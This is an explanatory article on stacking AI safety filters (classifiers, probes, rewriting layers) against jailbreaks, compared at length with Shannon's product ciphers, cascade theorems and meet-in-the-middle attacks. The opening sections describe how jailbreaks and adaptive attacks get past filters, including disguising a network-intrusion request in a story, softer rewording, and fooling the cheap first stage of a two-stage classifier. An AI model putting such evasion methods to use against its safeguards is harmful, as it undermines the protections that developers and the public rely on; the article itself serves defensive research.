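# Stacking different safety filters: does a product-cipher design beat the strongest single filter against jailbreaks?

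## Safety filters, jailbreaks and ciphers

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give dangerous help, for example with a cyberattack. To prevent this, developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and place checks around it, called safety filters. Both safeguards sometimes fail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help its developer meant it to refuse, and attackers keep finding new ones.

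The usual response is to run several safeguards at once. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) noted that developers were adopting this strategy, called defence-in-depth, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Each safeguard is a layer, and several layers running together make a stack. An attack succeeds only if it gets past every layer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for instance, lists trained refusals and classifiers around the model, with offline detection of abuse behind them. Developers also filter training data, restrict access and run evaluations before release. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* surveys all of these practices, but they are not layers in this sense because they do not assess individual requests.

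In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon argued in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* that alternating two different simple ciphers can give far more security than either gives alone. The question is whether stacking different safety filters similarly protects a model better than the strongest of those filters would by itself.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone wants a program for breaking into a hospital's network, and hides the request inside a long, harmless-looking story.

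The prompt usually reaches an input classifier first, which scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score exceeds the developer's threshold, the request stops there. Many input classifiers are guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which are separate language models trained to classify prompts or responses as allowed or not. Others are much cruder. A likelihood filter only measures how improbable the text is as ordinary language, which catches the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. The hospital story is fluent, so it passes a likelihood filter, but *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that fluency doesn't help a prompt get past a classifier that looks at meaning. Much of the hope for stacking rests on such differences in what each filter detects.

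An input classifier is a veto layer, which admits or blocks a text without changing it. A rewriting layer changes the prompt, for example by adding a safety reminder or by paraphrasing the request to try to remove its disguise. Such methods are common. Of the eleven defences that *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested on six publicly available models, six worked on the input side, through reflection, rewritten instructions or cues to behave well. Every later layer receives the altered text, so a rewriting layer's effect on the stack includes its effect on those layers.

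The model then receives the rewritten prompt and either answers or refuses, which depends heavily on how the user words the request. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, on 647 harmful requests, each worded at several levels of bluntness with the same aim. In eight tries per request at each level, the model answered 12 of the requests at least once in their bluntest wording and 340 in their most indirect.

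While the model works, it computes activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text at each stage of the calculation. A probe is a small classifier that receives those activations and returns a score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest version. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words) with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the score is

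score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ),

where *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. Above a chosen threshold, the system intervenes. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill: the best probes that Kramár and colleagues built cost over 10,000 times less than asking a language model for the same verdict. Google now uses probes of this sort in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

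Last, an output classifier assesses the model's response, often piece by piece as the model writes it. It can miss a harmful response written in code words, which may look innocent without the prompt that set up the code. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt first and then the response together with the prompt.

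Real stacks leave some of these layers out and add others. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, count six stages at which a developer can intervene, including when the model is trained and when it picks its next word. Stacks also differ in how they handle flagged requests. Usually the user gets a refusal, but when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed requests flagged by its classifiers to a less capable model.

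One common arrangement looks like a stack, but an attacker can beat it by fooling either of its two classifiers, whereas a true stack requires fooling both. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues had a cheap classifier screen all traffic and pass only the suspicious part, about a tenth, to an expensive classifier that made the decision. An exchange that the cheap classifier doesn't flag never reaches the expensive one.

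### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a method for turning a message into text that outsiders cannot read, and for turning it back. The sender and receiver share a setting called the key. Shannon defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, and the key determines which one is used.

A substitution cipher replaces each letter of a message with another, and its key is a scrambled alphabet. Shannon's example key replaces A with X, C with U, E with C, M with L and R with Z, so CAMERA becomes UXLCZX. A transposition cipher keeps the letters but reorders them, and its key is the reordering rule. For example, the rule "in every group of three, write the second letter, then the third, then the first" turns CAM ERA into AMC RAE.

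Substitution and transposition each hide something that the other leaves visible. Substitution disguises the letters but keeps their pattern, so both As in CAMERA are replaced by the same letter, in the same two places. Transposition changes the order of the letters but not the letters themselves, so a long message still has as many Es as ordinary English. A large number of possible keys does not remove these weaknesses. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ scrambled alphabets, but Shannon calculated that about thirty letters of enciphered English are enough, in principle, to leave only one sensible solution.

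A product cipher applies two or more ciphers in turn. Substituting the letters of CAMERA and then transposing them yields XLUZXC. Transposing first gives the same result because these two operations commute.

Cryptographers assess a cipher on the assumption that the attacker knows everything about it except the key. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out this rule in 1883. Shannon adopted it because he considered it "pessimistic and hence safe" and also realistic, since a designer must expect the enemy to find out the method in the long run.

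### Attackers who adapt

Tests of safety filters often break that rule by using fixed attacks made without reference to the stack under test, typically a published list of jailbreaks that once worked on some other model. An adaptive attacker instead searches for inputs that work against the defence in place by trying one, observing how close it came to working, and changing it. What the attacker can observe ranges from the model's inner workings to only the final text.

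Testing a defence with adaptive attacks instead of fixed ones can reverse the result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) cite Kerckhoffs in arguing that only a strong adaptive attacker gives a convincing test. They attacked twelve published defences, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in material that a model processes for its user). The original papers for most of these defences reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence in isolation, so their result is a strong reason to distrust tests that use fixed attacks but only indirect evidence about stacks.

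### Counting successes and false refusals

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. It depends partly on how many times the attacker tries each request and how the tester counts those tries. The tester can average over all attempts, or count a request as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working and the attacker makes ten attempts per request, the first method gives 10% and the second about 65%.

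Luo and Han measured how the success rate changes with the number of tries. They put 100 harmful requests to Vicuna, an early open-weight model, in plain words without a jailbreak. The success rate was 58% with 5 tries per request, 83% with 15, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the rates for the same numbers of tries were 5%, 5%, 6% and 9%. The judge that decides which answers count as harmful is usually another language model, which also makes mistakes. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the number of tries and the judge match.

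A false refusal is a harmless request that the stack or the model declines to answer. Stacking veto layers tends to produce more false refusals, because a harmless request, like a harmful one, has to get past every layer. The measured rate depends on which harmless requests the tester picks. A filter will do worse on test sets of requests that merely sound dangerous than on everyday chat. Published figures also use different units. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions, a figure that includes requests the classifiers were right to stop.

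### What it means to beat the strongest filter

A claim that a stack beats its strongest single filter could mean any of three things, and they need different evidence.

Beating the strongest single filter could mean letting fewer attacks through. To measure this, a tester runs the same list of attacks against the best layer alone and against the stack, then compares success rates. This standard is easy to meet with veto layers. If the developer adds another veto layer and leaves the best layer unchanged, the stack still stops every attack that the best layer stopped, so the success rate on that list cannot rise.

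Beating the strongest single filter could also mean making a successful attack harder to find. Anthropic took this as its aim for Fable 5. It considers it probably impossible to rule out every universal jailbreak, meaning one reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so it wants the remaining ones to be slow and costly enough for it to detect and stop them before wide use. Whether one system is harder to attack than another can depend on whether difficulty is measured in queries or hours. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for attacks that answered more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The testers found 2 such attacks in 226,000 queries against a single exchange classifier, and 5 in 569,000 against a two-stage system that uses less compute, or about one per 113,000 queries for each. Attacks on the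 two-stage system took 33 hours on average, less than attacks on the exchange classifier, where the only attack that answered all eight questions took 100 hours. The payment terms and the questions changed between the rounds, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the system. A jailbreak that is hard to find may also succeed often once it is known, since one that took 100 hours to find may take the next person a minute to copy.

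Finally, it could mean that protection is better at the same rate of false refusals. This is the fairest comparison for a developer who can tolerate only so many complaints, because anyone can make a single filter stricter by lowering its threshold. Karne made this comparison on 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording and answered in softer wording. With each monitor set to flag 1% of a large sample of harmless prompts, the best single monitor let through 153 of the 344. The best pair, blocking whenever either monitor flagged, let through 108, but it also flagged 1.8% of the harmless prompts. When Karne lowered the best single monitor's threshold until it also flagged 1.8%, it let through 116, which cut the pair's advantage from 45 requests to 8. When pairs and single monitors were both limited to flagging 1%, no pair of this kind beat the best single monitor.

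Karne's requests came from rewording, and no attacker was searching for a way past the monitors. The result at 1% therefore does not show how much longer an adaptive attacker would need to get past two monitors than to get past one.

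## Shannon's argument for alternating two kinds of cipher

Shannon also defined a cipher's work characteristic, which is the average labour, in man-hours for example, needed to find the key from a given amount of intercepted text. Two ciphers with the same number of keys can differ greatly on this measure, and his argument for alternating ciphers is about this labour.

The number of keys is a poor guide to a cipher's strength. A machine that tried one scrambled alphabet every microsecond would need about 3 × 10¹² years to find the key to a substitution cipher, yet people solve these ciphers with pencil and paper by testing the key in pieces. Someone who suspects that X stands for E can check whether X is common enough and has plausible neighbours without knowing any other letter, and rejecting that guess eliminates an enormous number of alphabets. If every test halved the remaining candidates,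 88 tests would be enough. Shannon considered being solvable piece by piece the crucial weakness of most ciphers.

### Two ways to combine ciphers

Shannon wrote *RT* for the product cipher that applies *T* first and then *R*. In his definition the sender chooses the two keys independently, which makes the product a cascade in today's terms. If *T* has *m* keys and *R* has *n*, the product has at most *mn* keys, and it can have far fewer because different pairs of keys may have the same overall effect.

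The weighted sum, *pT* + *qR*, puts each message through only one of the two ciphers. The sender picks *T* with probability *p* or *R* with probability *q*, where *p* + *q* = 1, and the choice becomes part of the key. For example, the sender might toss a coin to choose between substitution and transposition. Shannon proved that this adds very little to the attacker's uncertainty about the message, which exceeds the weighted average for the two separate ciphers by at most the uncertainty about the choice. For a coin toss, that is one bit.

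Shannon proved that a product cipher, which applies one cipher and then another, leaves the attacker at least as uncertain about the message as the first cipher alone would. The theorem assumes an attacker with unlimited time, so it does not address how much work breaking the cipher takes. It also compares the product only with the cipher applied first. Comparing a chain of independently keyed ciphers with its strongest member requires other theorems.

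### When repeating a pair gains nothing

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice achieves no more than doing it once. Simple substitution is idempotent in this sense. Encrypting CAMERA twice with the key that turned it into UXLCZX gives EKSUPK. A single scrambled alphabet that replaces C with E, A with K, M with S, E with U and R with P gives the same result. Any two scrambled alphabets combine into a third, so an attacker who intercepts a doubly substituted message faces the same kind of puzzle as with a single substitution. Shannon writes this as *TT* = *T* and notes that transposition with a fixed group length is idempotent too. *Composition of ciphers*, a set of lecture notes from Ca' Foscari University in Venice, gives a simpler example, in which moving every letter *k*₁ places along the alphabet and then *k*₂ places is the same as moving it *k*₁ + *k*₂ places once.

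A designer might hope to do better by alternating two such ciphers, *R* and *S*. Suppose that both are idempotent and that they commute, so that *RS* = *SR*. Then two rounds of the pair simplify as follows:

*RSRS* = *R*(*SR*)*S*
= *R*(*RS*)*S*, because *R* and *S* commute
= (*RR*)(*SS*)
= *RS*, because each is idempotent.

Two rounds are therefore equivalent to one, and the same steps reduce a hundred rounds to one. In *Cryptography*, a standard textbook, Stinson (1995) concludes that repeating a product of two idempotent ciphers can only help if the ciphers do not commute.

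That rules out the most obvious pair, single-letter substitution and transposition. Shannon noted that these commute, so repeating the pair adds nothing to a single pass of each. A single pass of both may still be harder to solve than either alone, because the transposition breaks up the patterns of repeated letters that a solver of substitution ciphers looks for.

Two ciphers can commute even when their order matters for particular keys. In an example from Stinson, the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, and multiples of 26 are dropped from every result. One cipher multiplies each letter's number by one of 12 usable secret values, and the other adds one of 26 secret values. Multiplying *x* by 3 and then adding 1 gives 3*x* + 1, whereas adding 1 first gives 3*x* + 3. But multiplying by 3 and then adding 3 also gives 3*x* + 3. Over all the keys, both orders produce the same 312 transformations,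 each equally likely. Because the attacker doesn't know the key, the order makes no difference to the attack.

A second round of two idempotent ciphers can produce a new cipher only if the two don't commute, but this condition doesn't measure how hard the new cipher is to solve. The same condition applies to any repeated pair of idempotent operations, so it matters whether safety filters commute.

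### Confusion, diffusion and mixing

Shannon began his explanation of how alternation could make a cipher harder to solve with the attacker's main tool, statistics. In a 200-letter substitution cipher, counting the letters alone cuts the number of plausible keys from a 27-digit number to a 15-digit one. He proposed two ways to make such counts less useful.

Diffusion spreads the regularities of the message over long stretches of the enciphered text. One of Shannon's examples replaces each letter with the sum of several successive letters, which makes the letter counts more even. The regularities of English remain, but only in long combinations of letters, so the attacker needs far more text to detect them.

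Confusion makes the relation between the key and anything the attacker can easily measure as complex as possible. In a substitution cipher, a letter that makes up an eighth of the text probably stands for E, which likely gives the attacker one entry of the key. With good confusion, every measurement depends on all parts of the key, so the attacker has to solve many complicated equations together and cannot start with an easy one.

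Shannon looked for both properties in the mathematical idea of a mixing transformation. In the space of all possible strings of, say, a thousand letters, the strings that make sense in English occupy a small region that is fairly easy to describe. A mixing transformation scatters that region evenly over the whole space, so that no simple description of it remains. Strictly, mixing requires an infinite space, because repeating a reversible operation on a finite one eventually brings everything back to where it started. Shannon used the idea loosely for ciphers.

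Shannon wrote that good mixing often comes from "repeated products of two simple non-commuting operations". He illustrated this with pastry dough, an example he took from the mathematician Eberhard Hopf. The cook rolls the dough into a thin slab, folds it over, and repeats. Rolling alone would only stretch a drop of colouring into a longer streak, but folding would lay parts of the streak on top of each other, so after enough repetitions the colour would run through the whole dough in fine threads.

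For text, Shannon suggested reordering the letters once and then alternating substitutions with simple sums of neighbouring letters, which he said "looks fairly good". Such a mix has no key, so it provides no secrecy by itself. He therefore placed it between two simple keyed ciphers, applying cipher *S* first, then the mix *F*, then cipher *T*. The arrangement needs both ciphers. Without *T*, the attacker can reverse the mix, which is public, and solve *S*. Without *S*, the result is much stronger than *T* alone but still not comparable to the full arrangement. The attacker can easily work known text through the mix, but not text that depends on an unknown key.

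### Two rounds by hand

Single-letter substitution commutes with transposition, so an example of useful alternation needs a different kind of substitution. Replacing letters in pairs is enough, and Shannon's list includes such ciphers.

This example uses four-letter words, with the letters again numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25 and multiples of 26 dropped. Each round starts with a substitution, which replaces each pair of letters *a* and *b* with *a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*. A transposition then swaps the second and third letters of the word. In ROCK, R is 17 and O is 14, so the substitution turns RO into 31 and 45, which reduce to 5 and 19, or FT. CK becomes MW in the same way. The table shows how ROCK and SOCK, which differ in a single letter, change over two rounds.

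| Step | ROCK | SOCK | Letters that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, substitute pairs | FTMW | GUMW | 2 |
| Round 1, swap | FMTW | GMUW | 2 |
| Round 2, substitute pairs | RDPL | SEQM | 4 |
| Round 2, swap | RPDL | SQEM | 4 |

After one round, the two encrypted words still match in half their letters, but after two rounds every letter differs. Neither step could do this alone, because repeating the pair substitution never carries a change from the first pair into the second, and swapping only moves the changed letter around. The swap in the first round puts one altered letter into each pair, and the second substitution then changes both letters of each pair. The order of the steps also matters. Swapping before substituting turns ROCK into TVYI after one round instead of FMTW.

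This toy cipher has diffusion but almost no confusion. Each letter of SQEM comes one place after the corresponding letter of RPDL. Because both steps only add and rearrange, raising the first letter of any word by one always raises all four letters of the result by one, which an attacker would soon notice. Replacing the formula with a scrambled table of all 676 letter pairs would normally remove this regularity, and the substitutions in Shannon's own recipe break up its sums in a similar way.

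Good mixing also has what Shannon called a "grave disadvantage". If one letter of the enciphered text is garbled in transmission, deciphering spreads the error over several letters of the message.

### What Shannon argued without proving

In the 1949 paper, Shannon proved theorems about how ciphers combine and how much an attacker with unlimited time can learn, but he did not prove that an alternating cipher takes a lot of work to break. He acknowledged that confusion and diffusion were hard to make precise enough for theorems, though he believed his general principles were correct. He wrote only that placing a mix between two simple ciphers "appears" to be very good, and he did not calculate how many rounds a cipher needs.

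He also explained why such a proof would be hard to get. A designer has to make sure that no method breaks the cipher easily, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Many earlier ciphers had resisted every known attack until analysts invented new ones to break them. He thought a designer could either describe the possible attacks in terms general enough to cover all of them, or build the cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious.

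### From alternation to AES

Most modern ciphers for bulk data follow his suggestion anyway. Pommerening's lecture notes, *Bitblock Ciphers*, describe the usual construction. The designer starts with an S-box, a small table that replaces a group of perhaps four to eight bits with another group. In each round, the cipher combines the data with some key bits, applies S-boxes side by side across the whole block, and rearranges the block's bits. Repeating these rounds gives a substitution-permutation network. The S-boxes provide most of the confusion, and the rearrangement provides the diffusion.

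The best-known and most widely used example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It works on blocks of 16 bytes (a byte is eight bits) and has a public S-box for single bytes. Its mixing layer combines several bytes to produce each new one, rather than only reordering bits. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds, each with a separate round key calculated from the main key. Because its round keys are related, AES is a product cipher but not a cascade. Shannon had already suggested that a designer could use the same simple ciphers, and even the same keys, more than once.

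A single round is far too weak to be secure, because each S-box sees only one byte and the mixing is simple arithmetic. More rounds compound the effect of both. Pommerening advises designers to add rounds until the measurable weaknesses are small enough, and then add more, because a good result on each known measure is necessary for security but not sufficient.

Attacks on shortened versions of AES indicate how large that margin is. Biryukov and Shamir's *Structural Cryptanalysis of SASAS* (2001) reported that the best attack of its type broke six rounds and that extending it to a seventh was impractical. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on shortened AES that its researchers found with the language model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack covers seven of the ten rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than the method it improves on,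 according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). It still requires an impractical number of chosen plaintexts, which are messages that the attacker selects and gets enciphered. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer Aumasson sees no threat to AES in the attack and suggests that the more significant result may be that the model found nothing stronger.

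### Proofs about alternating rounds

Mathematicians have since proved part of what Shannon could only argue. Their proofs concern pairwise independence. A cipher is pairwise independent if enciphering any two different blocks with the same randomly chosen key gives results distributed exactly like two different blocks drawn at random. A cipher that comes close enough to this resists two of the most important families of attack, differential and linear cryptanalysis. Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages through the rounds, much as the table above does for ROCK and SOCK. Linear cryptanalysis looks for simple sums of message bits and enciphered bits that come out the same more often than expected by chance.

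Liu, Pelecanos and colleagues (2024), in *Layout Graphs, Random Walks and the t-wise Independence of SPN Block Ciphers*, explain how the substitution and mixing layers work together. If two blocks have the same byte in some position, an S-box turns it into the same new byte in both, so substitution alone can never create a difference where there was none. The mixing layer can create one, but it uses simple arithmetic that turns a known difference into another known difference, which an attacker can track. Secret random S-boxes prevent this by making the size of each difference unpredictable. Liu and colleagues calculated how quickly the results approach the random ideal by following the positions in which two blocks agree from one round to the next.

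The number of rounds needed to prove that AES is close to pairwise independent depends heavily on the assumptions. These proofs aim for a distance of at most 2⁻¹²⁸ from pairwise independence. An earlier proof, from 2021, needed more than 9,000 rounds of AES to reach it. Liu and colleagues needed only seven rounds for a version of AES with random secret S-boxes. For the real S-box, they needed 192 rounds and had to remove most of the mixing layers to make the analysis possible. The claim that restoring those layers would do no harm was a conjecture.

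In *Pairwise independence of AES-like block ciphers*, Beyne, Leander and Schütt (2025) proved that 4*r* + 4 rounds of an AES variant are within 2¹⁴ × 2⁻⁴⁰ʳ of pairwise independence. With *r* = 4, 20 rounds are within 2⁻¹⁴⁶, which brings the number of rounds close to that of practical ciphers.

Even this is twice as many rounds as AES-128 has. The proof also assumes that every round key is random and independent of the others, whereas AES calculates them all from one key. Pairwise independence covers only attacks that compare two messages at a time. Liu and colleagues write that cryptographers "remain very far from rigorously justifying" the full security of AES. People trust AES mainly because decades of attacks on it have failed.

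### Taking five layers apart

Too few layers can leave an alternating cipher easy to break, even if every layer is secret. Biryukov and Shamir studied a cipher with five layers: S-boxes, mixing, S-boxes, mixing, S-boxes. Each S-box and each mixing layer was different and unknown to the attacker, who knew only the layout but could get messages of their choice enciphered.

The attacker begins with 256 blocks that are identical except in one byte, which takes each of its 256 possible values once. The first S-boxes relabel these values, so that byte still takes every value once. The first mixing layer spreads the variation over the block so that each byte either takes every value once or takes each of its values an even number of times. The second layer of S-boxes relabels the values and keeps this pattern. The second mixing layer destroys the pattern, but the 256 values of any byte would still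 total zero if the attacker could add them up bit by bit without carrying.

These hidden values go into the last layer of S-boxes, and the attacker sees the outputs. Each of the 256 possible outputs of an S-box corresponds to one unknown input. The zero total therefore gives the attacker an equation in those unknowns, and other sets of blocks give more equations. With enough equations, the attacker can use linear algebra to find a working equivalent of every S-box in the last layer. The attacker then reverses that layer and applies similar methods to the remaining four layers. The attack took 65,536 chosen plaintexts and a few seconds on one personal computer.

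Shannon had warned about this kind of piecemeal solution, though here the attacker solves whole layers one at a time instead of single letters of the key. A trace of the chosen pattern survives through the inner layers, so the attacker can solve the outermost layer without knowing the inner ones.

The result also shows that a proof of pairwise independence doesn't rule out attacks that use more than two messages at a time. Liu and colleagues proved that the same five-layer layout comes close to pairwise independence if its S-boxes are random and secret and its mixing layers spread changes as widely as possible. The remaining distance shrinks exponentially as the block gets longer. The attack gets around this guarantee by using 256 related messages at a time.

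Adding layers makes the method harder to apply. In 2001 Biryukov and Shamir could handle a sixth layer only if it reordered bits or mixed them in small groups, and even with simple reordering the attack was barely practical. With a reordering layer at each end, they could attack seven layers with somewhat more work. *Decomposition attack on SASASASAS* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2015) describes attacks on designs with up to nine secret layers, including some with the same S-box and block sizes as AES. Ten rounds of AES amount to about twenty layers. The AES S-box and mixing layer are public and the key has as few as 128 bits, while the five-layer cipher that was broken in seconds had about 113,000 bits of secret material.

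## When a chain of ciphers is as strong as its strongest member

No one has proved that AES is secure, but cryptographers have proved a good deal about the more modest question of whether a chain of ciphers, applied in turn, is at least as hard to break as its strongest member. It seems obvious that it should be, since adding a weak cipher shouldn't make a strong one worse.

The theorems cover only cascades, in which the ciphers have independent keys. No such theorem could hold for product ciphers in general, and Maurer and Massey (1993) give a simple example in *Cascade Ciphers*. An additive stream cipher generates a long keystream of zeros and ones from its key and adds it to the message bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. A sender who applies the cipher twice with the same key adds the same bits twice, which restores the original message.

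### A proof with an unstated condition

*On the Power of Cascade Ciphers* (Even and Goldreich, 1984) argues that a cascade of ciphers is at least as strong as its strongest member. The proof is a reduction that turns any method for breaking the cascade into a method for breaking each member.

Take a chain of two ciphers, C₁ followed by C₂. Suppose an attacker has a method that breaks the chain, given a few known messages and their enciphered versions. The attacker can use this method against C₂ alone:

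1. Choose any key for C₁.
2. Undo C₁ on each message known to have gone into C₂. The results are known messages for an artificial chain, whose first key the attacker chose.
3. Apply the method to the C₂ ciphertext that the attacker wants to read. This gives the message at the start of the artificial chain.
4. Encipher that message with C₁ to get the message that went into C₂.

If the chain were easy to break, C₂ would therefore be easy to break too, and a parallel argument covers C₁.

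The second step is the weak point. Real attackers usually know something about the messages, for example that they are in English, and a method for breaking the chain may depend on this. But undoing C₁ on English text normally produces gibberish, so the messages in the artificial chain are gibberish and the method may fail on them. Maurer and Massey noticed that the proof works only if the attacker cannot exploit the statistics of the messages, a condition that Even and Goldreich had not stated. They called this condition "uninterestingly restrictive", because most successful attacks in the history of cryptology exploited those statistics.

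### How a useless cipher can undo a perfect one

Maurer and Massey also gave a counterexample small enough to check by hand. In it, two ciphers encrypt single letters from the alphabet A, B, C, D. Each has two equally likely keys, and the sender uses a key only once.

| Letter in | C₁, key 0 | C₁, key 1 | C₂, key 0 | C₂, key 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | C | C | D |
| B | D | D | D | C |
| C | A | B | A | A |
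| D | B | A | B | B |

Suppose the sender only ever sends A or B, and the attacker knows this. C₁ is then useless, because it turns A into C and B into D whichever key the sender chose. C₂ is perfect, because it turns A and B each into C or D with equal probability, so the attacker learns nothing from the result.

Now the sender applies C₁ first and C₂ second. C₁ turns A into C, and C₂ turns C back into A under both of its keys. Likewise, B becomes D and then B again. The chain transmits every message unchanged, although one of its two ciphers is perfectly secure for those messages.

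C₂ is secure only for the letters A and B, and C₁ converts these into the two letters that C₂ does not hide. The opposite order is safe because C₂ turns the message into C or D at random, which C₁ then turns into A or B with equal probability, whatever the message was. The counterexample also disappears if all four letters are equally common. C₂ alone then reveals half of all messages, since a ciphertext of A always means C and one of B always means D. The chain also reveals half, so it is no weaker than C₂, as Even and Goldreich's theorem requires.

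### Why the first cipher is safe

The order matters in this example because only the first cipher receives the real messages. Maurer and Massey proved that a cascade is at least as hard to break as its first cipher, even if the attacker knows the message statistics. In their proof, they imagine an oracle, a helper who gives the attacker every key except the first.

The oracle cannot make the attacker's task harder, because the attacker can ignore the keys. An attacker who uses them can strip off all the later ciphers, leaving only the first cipher, applied to the same messages as before. The keys don't help break the first cipher because they are unrelated to its key. Someone attacking that cipher alone could make up later keys at random and be in the same position. Breaking the chain with the oracle's help is therefore exactly as hard as breaking the first cipher, and breaking the chain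 without help is at least as hard.

Shannon's similar theorem assumed an attacker with unlimited time. Maurer and Massey's proof covers the work of breaking a cipher, for almost any reasonable definition of "work" and "breaking". It assumes that enciphering with a known key takes negligible effort, and that the attacker gets ciphertext in complete blocks. The second assumption matters because an attacker who sees only half a block at the end of the chain may not be able to undo the later ciphers.

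If the ciphers commute, any of them can count as the first, so the cascade is at least as hard to break as its strongest member. Additive stream ciphers commute because the order of addition makes no difference. For example, adding the keystream 0110 to the message 1011 gives 1101, and then adding the keystream 1100 gives 0001. Adding the keystreams in the reverse order gives 0111 and then 0001. These ciphers also work on single bits, so the assumption about complete blocks doesn't restrict them.

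To gain strength by repeating two idempotent ciphers, as in Shannon's argument for alternation, a designer needs ciphers that do not commute. Commuting ciphers are better if the goal is only to ensure that the chain is no weaker than its best cipher.

Based on this result, Maurer and Massey recommended adding together the outputs of a few keystream generators, each built on a different design principle, instead of building one large generator on a single principle. For example, one generator could depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers and another on a different hard problem. No one can prove that any particular generator is secure, but the sum is insecure only if every principle fails, so the designer does not need to know which generator is secure.

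The drawback of this advice is that the generators have to share the available budget and key length. Each still needs a key long enough that nobody can try every key, and Maurer and Massey suggest 100 bits. They thought such a chain would usually be much stronger than its strongest link, but offered this only as a conjecture.

### Meeting in the middle

Even and Goldreich had hoped that a chain of ciphers would be much stronger than any of its members. Goldreich's thesis, *On the Security of Cryptographic Protocols and Cryptosystems* (1983), reports their conjecture that the strength of a cascade grows exponentially with the number of ciphers, and says they despaired of proving it. A proof that long cascades take more than polynomial time to break would also settle the open question of whether P ≠ NP, by showing that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve.

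Chaining two ciphers mostly fails to add the hoped-for strength. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American standard before AES, worked on 64-bit blocks and had a 56-bit key. That allows 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, which became too few as computers got faster. An obvious remedy was to encipher twice with two independent keys. Kaliski, Rivest and Sherman (1988) warned that this would gain nothing if DES were idempotent, as simple substitution is, but DES is not. Two keys have 2¹¹² combinations, about 5 × 10³³, which is too many to try.

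The attacker doesn't have to try them all. Someone who knows one message block and its doubly enciphered version can work from both ends:

1. Encipher the message block once under each of the 2⁵⁶ possible first keys, and store the results in a table.
2. Decipher the final block once under each of the 2⁵⁶ possible second keys, and look up each result in the table.
3. Whenever a result matches, note the two keys as a candidate pair.

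The right pair must match because both calculations arrive at the block between the two encryptions. The work is 2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ operations, only twice as many as for single DES. About 2⁴⁸ wrong pairs also match by chance, because there are 2¹¹² pairs and only 2⁶⁴ possible middle blocks. Checking them against a second known block almost certainly leaves only the right one.

This is the meet-in-the-middle attack. Pommerening traces the name to Merkle and Hellman in 1981, who formalised a method that analysts had earlier used against rotor machines. Its main drawback is the memory it needs. A table with 2⁵⁶ entries of 15 bytes, enough for a block and a key, needs about a million terabytes. An attacker with less memory can process the keys in batches, but has to repeat the second step for every batch, so time multiplied by memory stays near 2¹¹². With room for 2⁴⁰ entries, the attack takes about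 2⁷² operations. For longer chains, *Efficient Dissection of Composite Problems* (Dinur, Dunkelman and colleagues, 2012) presents attacks that make much better use of limited memory.

Double encryption does help an attacker's victim a little. Aiello, Bellare and colleagues (1998), in *Security Amplification by Composition*, measured how much in the ideal-cipher model, which treats the cipher as a separate random permutation of the blocks for every key. The attacker can try the cipher on any key and block but finds no structure to exploit. The attacker's advantage measures how well they can tell the enciphered blocks from the output of a fresh random permutation, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always. After *t* trials with a 56-bit key, the advantage is at most

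*t* / 2⁵⁶ against single encryption, and
*t*² / 2¹¹² against double encryption.

The second bound is the square of the first. With 2⁴⁵ trials, the attacker's advantage is about one in 2,000 against the single cipher and one in four million against the double one. But both bounds reach 1 at 2⁵⁶ trials, so double encryption mainly hinders attackers who stop well short of that number. Aiello and colleagues concluded that security is "not a number, but a function of the resources invested". They also showed that no attack that ignores the cipher's structure can do much better than a meet-in-the-middle attack. The reduced advantage at low numbers of trials is useful in practice when someone attacks many users at once and needs only one success, and Hoang and Tessaro proved that double encryption is a sound defence in that setting.

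### Three passes and more

A third pass makes a large difference. In *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*, Bellare and Rogaway calculated how many queries an attacker needs for an advantage of one half, again in the ideal-cipher model with the key and block lengths of DES. They got 2⁵⁵ for single encryption, 2⁵⁵·⁵ for double and more than 2⁷⁸·⁵ for triple. An attacker can still meet in the middle of a triple chain, but one side contains two unknown keys.

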